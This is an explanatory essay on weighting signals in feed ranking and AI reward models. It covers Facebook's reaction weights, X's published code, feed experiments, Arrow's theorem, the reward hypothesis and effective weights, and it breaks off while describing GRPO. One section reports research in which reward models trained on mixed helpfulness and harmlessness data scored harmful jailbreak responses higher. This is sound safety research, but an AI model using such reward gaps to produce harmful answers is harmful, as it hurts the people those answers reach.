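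Facebook's penalty worked on ordinary posts but failed on the few that were spreading fastest. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving a score of 400 drops a post below rivals that score 300, but a post that scores a billion still has 500 million after halving, far more than any other post.

The formula X now publishes has less room for this error. Apart from viewing time, it weights probabilities, which can't exceed one, so the weighted sum can't exceed the total of the positive weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, if a post's predicted unwelcome actions outweigh the welcome ones, the code also squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, where the post ranks below all the others.

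### The angry reaction

Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages:

| When | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

Facebook gave all its reaction emoji the same weight for three years, although staff had evidence by 2019 that they meant different things. Angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts, and people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on a post that wasn't a joke. In 2019 staff proposed giving the reactions different weights, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later attributed this to caution about distinguishing between emotions. When Facebook decided in July 2020 to give the angry reaction its own weight, staff asked the communications department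 whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. This is unusually direct evidence about a single weight, but Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the effects. Facebook was also making other changes at about the same time, such as raising the weights of "love" and "sad" and no longer counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The angry emoji's weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5 before the final cut, so the results don't measure the original weight's effect.

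Some commentators thought the coverage was misleading. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" but that people used it far more often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that "love" therefore had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted.

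The totals support part of this. At five points each, a week of love reactions is worth 55 billion points and a week of angry reactions about 2 billion. Likes add another 63 billion, so anger supplied less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. Facebook clearly had not built a formula to reward anger above all else, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* reasonably suggested a headline about all the new emoji.

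But a feed ranks posts against each other, and the totals don't show which posts got the angry reactions. Suppose Facebook shows two posts to a thousand people each. A bakery's post gets 100 likes and 10 loves, and a false health story gets 60 likes and 30 angry reactions.

| Weights | Bakery | False health story |
|---|---|---|
| Love 5, angry 5 | 150 | 210 |
| Love 1.5, angry 1.5 | 115 | 105 |
| Love 2, angry 0 | 120 | 60 |

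With the 2017 weights, the false story ranks higher, even if people left billions of hearts on other posts. The objection therefore rebuts the claim that Facebook's formula mostly promoted anger, but not the staff's claim that the weight gave an advantage to a particular group of bad posts.

The Cato Institute also argued that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest. It probably does show stronger feeling, but people who feel strongly about a post don't necessarily want to see more like it. Zuckerberg had encouraged a user to click "angry" to express dislike, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often. Wolfe's better point is that people can be angry for good reason, for example at a video of police abuse. A weight of zero removes the boost from that video as well as from the hoax.

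The emoji were a small part of the score. In 2018, an angry comment of five words was worth six angry emoji, and Facebook couldn't lower the weight of angry comments alone because all significant comments shared one weight. Facebook often set other weights high to promote new features, and live video could count for up to 600 times the normal value. The company capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

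### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter released part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that in the first version a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon replaced these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5, half the old one. The table converts the weights into likes. Its revised 2023 figures are from PostEverywhere, which sells posting software, and its 2026 figures are from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) by Foreground Digital, a marketing agency.

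| Action | First 2023 list | Revised 2023 list | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reply | 54 | 27 | 10 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 150 | 150 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | not listed | 40 |
| "Not interested" or similar feedback | | −148 | −86 |
| Report | | −738 | −468 |

The weight on a reply, relative to a like, has fallen by four-fifths since the first list. The effect of replies on the feed may not have fallen by the same proportion, because the weights now apply to predictions from a different model. According to comments in X's code, the weights also account for how often each action happens, so part of the high weight on copying a link makes up for its rarity.

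X has been inconsistent about what it discloses. The 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them. In January 2026 the company published a new version without the weights. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could tell that a block counted against a post, but not how much. The August 2026 release restored the weights, along with filters and settings, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't check that X runs the code it publishes.

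The weight on replies has been controversial for the same reason as Facebook's weight on comments. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users whose feeds researchers collected in September and October 2024. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that matched their stated values, but often replied to posts that clashed with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, yet seemed to have a greater influence on the feed than more common actions did. The study was observational and couldn't vary the weight on replies, so it can't establish that the weight caused this effect.

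Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company already knew about the problem. Bier said the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke), and that X had reduced it by an order of magnitude by giving replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, so the result is four times the usual weight, not 15 times. Bier gave no data, and a former executive has reason to describe the fix generously. But the account links a change in a weight to a change in the feed, which very few public statements do.

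In December 2026 Mick found another change in the code. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and says it doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. Mick thinks this rule is active but can't confirm it, because the last switch for it isn't in the public code. Another rule, which X has written but not turned on, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts per hundred likes. X calls this measure "negativity".

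Under these rules, a reply's value depends on who wrote the post and what kind of post it is. Facebook similarly used different multipliers for friends and strangers in 2018. It cut the weight of strangers' comments by 70%, but this didn't keep quarrels out of the feed.

### YouTube's changes of measure

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on views, which rewarded clickbait. In 2012 YouTube switched its emphasis to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%.

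Watch time can also include an hour that someone wishes they hadn't spent, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It calls time spent on videos rated four or five stars "valued watch time". Most people never see or answer a survey, so YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings they would have given. It ranks videos using these predictions along with clicks, watch time, likes, dislikes and shares.

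Each measure can pick a different winner. Suppose YouTube offers three videos to a thousand people each:

| Video | Views | Minutes per view | Watch time | Share rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 50 min | 10% | 5 min |
| Celebrity feud | 40 | 6 | 240 min | 40% | 96 min |
| Bicycle repair | 30 | 5 | 150 min | 80% | 120 min |

The video with the misleading title ranks first by views, the feud video by watch time, and the repair video by valued watch time. YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives these measures, so outsiders can't tell how often a good predicted rating outweighs a few more minutes of viewing. Almost all the evidence that the changes helped viewers comes from YouTube itself.

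### Ranking compared with no ranking

Independent researchers can rarely change a platform's weights, so they more often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which tests the whole algorithm. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) reports an influential experiment of this kind.

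The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how they felt about each side after reading them.

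The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
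| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. People were therefore using it more while liking its political tweets less, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that a ranked feed simply gives people what they want, at least for politics. For tweets in general, the participants did slightly prefer Twitter's choices.

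Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had asked to see. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. These results are only a rough guide to a full feed, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half of them had already been selected for engagement.

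The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They reported how they felt immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

The experiment can't show whether the anger in the ranked feed came from the high weight on replies that Twitter published a few weeks later, because Twitter's ranking differed from the chronological feed in many ways. For example, it could recommend tweets from strangers, and it used predictions of what each person would do. A version with a low weight on replies might have contained just as much anger.

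### Changing the ranking itself

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, which has made a stronger kind of experiment possible. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one such experiment, led by the psychologist William Brady and published in Nature. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", ranked posts from very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

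Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed consistently had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This is consistent with Facebook's report that removing the angry emoji from the score didn't reduce activity, though that report was about activity rather than enjoyment.

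The researchers built the feeds themselves, so they knew exactly what each one did, whereas nobody outside Twitter could say this about Twitter's feed in February 2023. But the diversified feed changed several things at once, and the release doesn't separate the effect of demoting prolific posters from that of demoting toxic posts. The experiment therefore shows that a different ranking rule can improve a feed, but not which weight matters most.

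The engagement feed in the Bluesky experiment didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is compatible with the Polish party's shift from half negative to 80% negative posts, because the party was a professional operation responding to a formula that ranked its posts for everyone on Facebook. The Bluesky experiment changed what 2,000 people read, and the people who wrote those posts had no reason to notice.

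## Can unlike signals be put on one scale at all?

Facebook once counted a significant comment as 30 likes, and X's August 2026 code counted a reply as ten likes. We can't judge which figure is closer to right without knowing what would make one right. People arguing about this often treat three separate problems as one.

The easiest problem is that signals have different units, such as seconds of viewing and numbers of clicks. Rescaling solves this. If X recorded viewing time in minutes instead of seconds, it could produce the same feed by making the weight on viewing time 60 times as large.

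Signals also differ in meaning, even when they share a unit. One reply may thank the author and another may be furious, and giving both the same weight does not account for that difference. Better information can help. For example, a platform could use a model to judge the tone of each reply, then weight friendly and hostile replies separately.

The hardest problem would remain even if a designer knew exactly what every signal meant. People want both comfort and accuracy from a chatbot, and there may be no fact about how much comfort makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Values with no common unit in this sense are *incommensurable*. A designer can rescale the numbers for comfort and accuracy to the same range, but that doesn't show how much comfort a given amount of accuracy is worth.

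### A weight is an exchange rate

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves that giving the largest weight to the most important signal is inconsistent with adding the scores up, even when every signal runs from 0 to 100. It describes weighting by importance as standard practice in the indices that international organisations use to rank countries.

Their argument is short. Suppose a post loses one unit of signal j, which has weight wⱼ, and gains s units of signal r, which has weight wᵣ. Its total stays the same if the gain equals the loss:

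wᵣ × s = wⱼ, so s = wⱼ ÷ wᵣ

So s is a constant exchange rate between the two signals. It doesn't depend on how much of each signal the post already had, so the thousandth comment is worth as many likes as the first.

Importance is different because it doesn't depend on units. In Munda and Nardo's example, a sustainability index lets €100 million of extra national income offset the loss of one percentage point of protected species. If the index switches to income per person, the same trade in a country of a million people is one point for €100 each. The weight on income has to rise enormously to keep the trade the same, even though income has become no more important.

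Rescaling can change the exchange rate by accident. Suppose a designer scores each video by adding the probability of a like to the viewing time as a fraction of the longest viewing time on offer. Video A has a 50% chance of a like and people watch it for 20 seconds. Video B has a 30% chance and people watch it for 50. If the longest time is 100 seconds, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8. Then someone uploads a video that people watch for 400 seconds. A now scores 0.55 and B scores 0.425, so A ranks above B. A like is now worth 400 seconds of viewing instead of 100, even though the designer hasn't changed the weights.

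Munda and Nardo recommend finding weights by asking directly about trades. A judge looks at two items that differ in only two signals and adjusts one signal until the items seem equally good. With n signals, n − 1 such judgements determine all the weights. In its survey about meaningful feedback, Facebook asked about importance. To learn about weights, it would have had to ask how many likes people would give up for a comment. But Munda and Nardo admit that their method is difficult, and it requires scores without uncertainty, while predictions of behaviour are always uncertain.

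### Rules that limit the trading

A sum is *compensatory*, meaning that enough of one signal makes up for any loss in another. Under X's August weights, a 1% chance that the viewer will report a post lowers the post's score by 2.34 points, which 585 more seconds of predicted viewing would offset. It is debatable whether nearly ten minutes of viewing should cancel a 1% chance of a report.

Other rules limit such trades. The invented scores below, out of 100, are for four draft answers to the same question.

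| Answer | Warmth | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Friendly | 90 | 50 | 55 | 195 |
| Plain | 40 | 65 | 60 | 165 |
| Terse | 20 | 30 | 95 | 145 |

Each of four reasonable rules picks a different winner:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Add the three scores | Gushing |
| Discard answers below 50 for accuracy, then add | Friendly |
| Rank by accuracy, and use the other scores only to break ties | Terse |
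| Of any two answers, prefer the one that is ahead on more scores | Plain |

The gushing answer gets the highest total because its warmth makes up for its mistakes. An accuracy threshold of 50 prevents this, but an answer can then pass or fail by a single point, and above 50 warmth can still make up for errors. If accuracy has strict priority, one point of it outweighs any amount of warmth and helpfulness, so the terse answer would win even if it helped nobody.

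The plain answer beats each of the others on two of the three scores. But comparing answers in pairs ignores how large the differences are, so the plain answer beats the friendly one despite being 50 points colder. This rule can also produce a cycle, in which one answer beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

Munda and Nardo conclude that weights can express importance only under a pairwise rule like this one. They are right about what weights mean in a sum. But a designer may reasonably care about a 50-point difference in warmth, and that requires accepting some exchange rate between warmth and the other signals.

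### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Chang (2013) remarks in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. In a weak sense, it means that one option may be better than another but nobody can say how much better. In a stronger sense, it means that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Both kinds of incommensurability are a problem for a weighted sum, which requires definite amounts.

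The best-known argument for the stronger sense comes from Joseph Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly nicer office, would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. A composite score can't reproduce this pattern, because if two answers both score 70 and correcting a typing error raises one of them to 70.1, that answer ranks first.

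Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but that we know too little to tell. John Broome and others instead attribute the difficulty to vagueness. It may be indeterminate which career is better, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

Ruth Chang agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be compared. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, whom she calls *on a par*. A very bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make comparison with Mozart impossible. Critics have disputed this claim.

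Whichever of these views is right, a designer who counts a comment as exactly 2.5 likes is being more precise than the reasons for the figure allow. If the problem is ignorance, a correct exchange rate may exist, but nobody can yet justify a precise figure. If it is vagueness, a range of rates may be equally defensible, and if the options are on a par, there may be no correct rate to find.

Comparisons also depend on their purpose. A career in law may be plainly better than one in music for financial security, even if neither is the better life overall. Similarly, a comment may be worth a measurable number of likes in getting people to post more, an effect Facebook studied when it chose its weights. This puts comments and likes on a common scale, but only for someone whose sole aim is to increase posting.

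### Doesn't every choice reveal a rate?

A feed has to show some post first, and whoever chooses that post gives up some of one signal for some of another. There is therefore arguably an exchange rate between the signals, even if nobody writes it down. This is a good reason to write the weights down, because a designer who declines to choose a rate will still make these trades.

But a single choice gives only a lower or upper bound on the rate. In the earlier example of two posts, A was five percentage points more likely to get a like, while B had a 3% chance of a comment and A had a 1% chance. If an editor puts B first, a comment is worth at least 2.5 likes to that editor in this case.

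If both posts' chances of a comment rise by 40 percentage points, to 41% for A and 43% for B, the same editor might put A first, because a few more comments add little to a crowded thread. The differences between the posts are the same as before, so no constant weight fits both choices. A curved formula, in which each extra comment counts for less than the one before, could fit them. The editor's choices may therefore follow a scoring rule that isn't a weighted sum.

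Choosing an option also doesn't prove that it was better. A person can reasonably choose a career in law over one in music even if neither is better.

Using different rates for the same trade is wasteful, though. Suppose one team at a platform gives up three likes to gain one comment, and another gives up one comment to gain two likes. The platform ends up with one fewer like and the same number of comments.

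Philosophers raise a similar worry about careers. Someone might switch from music to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the original, even though each step looks reasonable. Broome answers that people should stick to their earlier choice unless they are prepared to disown it. For a platform, this would mean using the same rate whenever it makes the same kind of trade. This is a good argument for consistency, but any consistent rate would satisfy it, so it doesn't help to choose the rate.

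### Merging rankings

A designer might hope to avoid exchange rates by ignoring the amounts. Each signal puts the posts in an order, and the designer could merge these orders in the way that an election merges ballots. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of doing this can meet a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* discusses them for voters. For signals, they are:

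- The method gives a complete ranking, without circles, for every possible combination of orders.
- If every signal puts post A above post B, so does the final ranking.
- No signal is a "dictator", whose order of any two posts always prevails.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how the signals order A and B, and not on any other post.

The last condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is easy to break. With four posts, the Borda count, an old voting method, gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. The encyclopedia's example has three voters, but it works equally well with signals. Suppose likes give the order A, B, C, D, while comments and shares both give B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the order by likes changes to A, C, D, B, then B drops to 9 points and A wins, although the order of A and B is the same as before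 on every signal. A voter could exploit this by dishonestly putting B last. When critics pointed this out, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people.

Each rule for ranking the four draft answers violates something Arrow required. Strict priority makes accuracy a dictator, and comparing answers in pairs can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A weighted sum can meet all four conditions, provided that a post's scaled values don't depend on other posts, as they did in the example of the 400-second video. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums because Arrow assumed that the only information available is the order in which each signal ranks the posts, and a weighted sum uses more than that.

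The economist Amartya Sen showed that using amounts instead of rankings doesn't remove the impossibility unless the amounts can also be compared with one another. Timing views to the millisecond therefore doesn't help a designer who can't compare seconds with likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records that Arrow had rejected such comparisons between people's welfare, writing that they have "no meaning". A weighted sum makes the comparison through its weights, so it escapes Arrow's theorem only by assuming the exchange rates that the designer had hoped to avoid.

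Using grades can partly avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If a designer grades every post as excellent, good or poor on each of three signals, ranking posts by their middle grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes a related method for scientists who judge rival theories by several criteria. But "good" has to mean the same for likes as for comments. If the standards may differ between signals, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

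Arrow's theorem may matter less for feeds than it first appears, because it concerns methods that must work for every possible combination of rankings. If likes, comments and shares usually produce similar rankings of posts, comparing posts in pairs may rarely produce a cycle.

### When one reward can express a goal

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to express the whole goal as a single reward. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number received over time.

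Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
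| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event |

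Completeness rules out incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all between justice and mercy. A reward can express indifference between the fruits by giving both the same number, but it can't express the lack of any preference between justice and mercy, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore urges designers to ask whether their goal fits all five axioms before they write down a reward.

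Independence and continuity rule out some very ordinary goals. Suppose a company wants as many heart reactions as possible, provided that average accuracy is at least 50 out of 100:

| Version of the chatbot | Hearts per 1,000 answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 70 |
| A and C, half the answers each | 5 | 60 |
| B and C, half the answers each | 25 | 55 |

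The company prefers A to B because B fails the accuracy test. But if C writes half the answers and A or B writes the rest, both mixtures pass, and the company prefers the one with B because it gets more hearts. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the company's goal exactly. A reward with a penalty for errors comes close, but the size of the penalty sets another exchange rate, between errors and hearts. Engineers can also enforce a limit on errors during training, separately from the reward.

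The γ-indifference axiom excludes goals that depend on earlier events, such as not telling the same joke twice. A designer can often express such goals by letting the reward depend on a record of the conversation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward based only on the current situation, and gave an efficient way to check whether a particular task is one of them.

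Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. The five axioms help locate the disagreement, because anyone who thinks a single reward can't represent a goal should be able to name the axiom that goal breaks.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but the reward might be a complicated function of likes and comments rather than a weighted sum. For example, the editor who cared less about extra comments in a crowded thread could satisfy all five axioms.

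### When the data leave out the context

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when these choices depend on "hidden context" that the data don't record, such as who the person was or what instructions they were following. The paper proves that the usual training method then ranks answers by Borda count, which in this setting is an answer's average probability of beating another one. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn at random.

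In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of customers and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. On average, customers gain 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But an answer with the information loses four comparisons out of five to the same answer without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

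The data show which answer won each comparison but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't in general recover the average benefit of each answer. Comparisons are usually enough if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Ignoring the strength of preferences can be useful, because it can prevent a few people with extreme preferences from determining the result.

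The same thing happens when developers merge comparisons made for different purposes. If half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, an answer's Borda count is the average of the share of other answers it beats on helpfulness and the share it beats on harmlessness. Instructions for picking a lock might beat 95% of answers on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, for an average of 62.5%. A refusal that beats 10% on helpfulness and 95% on harmlessness averages 52.5%, so it ranks below the instructions. The Borda count is therefore a weighted sum of the two rankings, and the mix of data sets the weights, whether or not anyone chose the mix for that purpose.

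Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged about half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used the models to score safe and harmful responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
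|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is a value near the bottom of the range of possible values that a model predicts for each answer. This penalises answers that do well on one objective and badly on the other. Using it roughly halved the failures and lowered agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. The method does not require knowing which objective each annotator applied.

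The Borda result applies to models trained on comparisons, so it doesn't cover Meta's heart model, which estimates how often something happens. Hidden context affects that model too, because a heart that means "good answer" and one that means "goodbye" have the same label in its training data.

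## Why does a signal's weight differ from its influence?

Weights set how much of one signal makes up for a loss of another, but they don't show how much each signal affects the ranking. Suppose a feed gives likes and comments equal weight, and every post has the same chance of a comment. Comments then add the same amount to every score, so likes alone decide the ranking.

The number in the formula is a signal's *nominal weight*. The signal's influence also depends on how much it varies between items and on whether it rises and falls with the other signals.

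### Weight and spread

The standard way to measure influence uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. (The standard deviation is its square root.) Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. If a composite S is the sum of signals x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, its variance therefore splits into one term per signal:

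Var(S) = w₁Cov(x₁, S) + w₂Cov(x₂, S) + … + wₙCov(xₙ, S)

Dividing each term by the total gives shares that add up to one. The share for signal i is its *effective weight*:

effective weight = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, S) ÷ Var(S)

Suppose a designer scores a chatbot's answers for accuracy and warmth and gives each a weight of 0.5. The two scores are unrelated, and warmth varies four times as much as accuracy. For unrelated signals, each term is the squared weight times the variance:

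| Signal | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 1/17, or 6% |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 × 16 = 4 | 16/17, or 94% |

The total correlates at 0.97 with warmth and only 0.24 with accuracy, so in practice it mostly measures warmth. Giving the two signals equal influence would require weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on warmth.

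By the same arithmetic, a signal with a very large weight can have ordinary influence. X's August weights, for example, are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Suppose that, among the posts competing for one viewer's attention, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the predicted chance of a like and 0.01 percentage points for that of a report. Likes then typically move the score by 0.025 and reports by 0.0234. If the two are unrelated, reports have an effective weight of about 47%. If a filter has already removed most of the posts that people would report, and the standard deviation for reports falls to 0.001 percentage points, their effective weight drops below 1%. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate effective weights from published code without data on the posts.

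### Counting one thing twice

Correlated signals can distort a composite even when they all vary equally. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) imagine a dean who scores professors on publications, teaching and administration. The dean rescales the three scores to the same standard deviation and gives each a weight of one third. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both.

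Publications then contribute 1 unit to the variance of the total. Teaching and administration each contribute 1.7, with 1 from their own variance and 0.7 from their covariance with each other. Dividing by the total variance of 4.4 gives effective weights of 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others. If teaching and administration were perfectly correlated, they would be the same measurement entered twice, and together they would account for 80% of the variance.

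Facebook's MSI score counted comments and reshares both directly and through its "downstream" term. If divisive posts tended to raise all three, divisiveness had more influence on the feed than any single weight suggested.

When two signals are negatively correlated, one of them can have a negative effective weight despite its positive nominal weight. Suppose that in the earlier example warmer answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5. Accuracy now contributes 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25 to the variance, and warmth contributes 0.25 × (16 − 2) = 3.5. The effective weight of accuracy is therefore −0.25 / 3.25, or about −8%. The answers with the highest totals tend to be less accurate than average, even though accuracy has half of the nominal weight.

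### Stated and actual influence in published rankings

A negative share is hard to interpret as a portion, and the formula also misses nonlinear relationships. Paruolo and colleagues therefore use a related measure, the average percentage by which an index's variance would fall if one component could be held fixed. When components are correlated, these percentages overlap and add up to more than 100. The table gives some of their results for the United Nations' Human Development Index, a university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, and the Sustainable Society Index, which scores countries.

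| Index | Component | Stated weight | Variance removed by fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income per person | 33% | 84% |
| | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| University ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 81% |
| | Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 21% |
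| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

In the Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. All four components put countries in roughly the same order, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, employers' opinions had half the weight of the teaching ratio but about two and a half times its influence. The two parts of the Sustainable Society Index had equal weights but very unequal influence, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated.

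Weight and influence sometimes match. In the 2010 version of the Human Development Index, the three equally weighted components had nearly equal influence. But when there is a mismatch, designers often can't fix it by changing the weights. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would give each component its stated importance in the five indices that used simple weighted sums. In four of the five, this was impossible without making some weights negative.

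Whether "importance" should mean influence on the variance is debatable. A government that raises its enrolment score by one point still gains only a third as much as it would by raising its life expectancy score by one point, because enrolment has a third of the weight. The nominal weight is therefore the right number for someone deciding what to improve, while the effective weight helps explain why some countries rank above others.

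Some index builders choose weights to account for the difference between weight and influence. The 2012 Global Innovation Index gave two components, online creativity and creative goods and services, half the weight of the others. *Statistical Tests on the Global Innovation Index* (Saisana and Philippas, 2012) describes these weights as "scaling coefficients and not as importance coefficients", meant to balance the components' contributions.

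### The same sum inside training

A chatbot in training learns from differences between answers it has written itself, so the spread of each reward matters there as well. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each receives a total reward. The method then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

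advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

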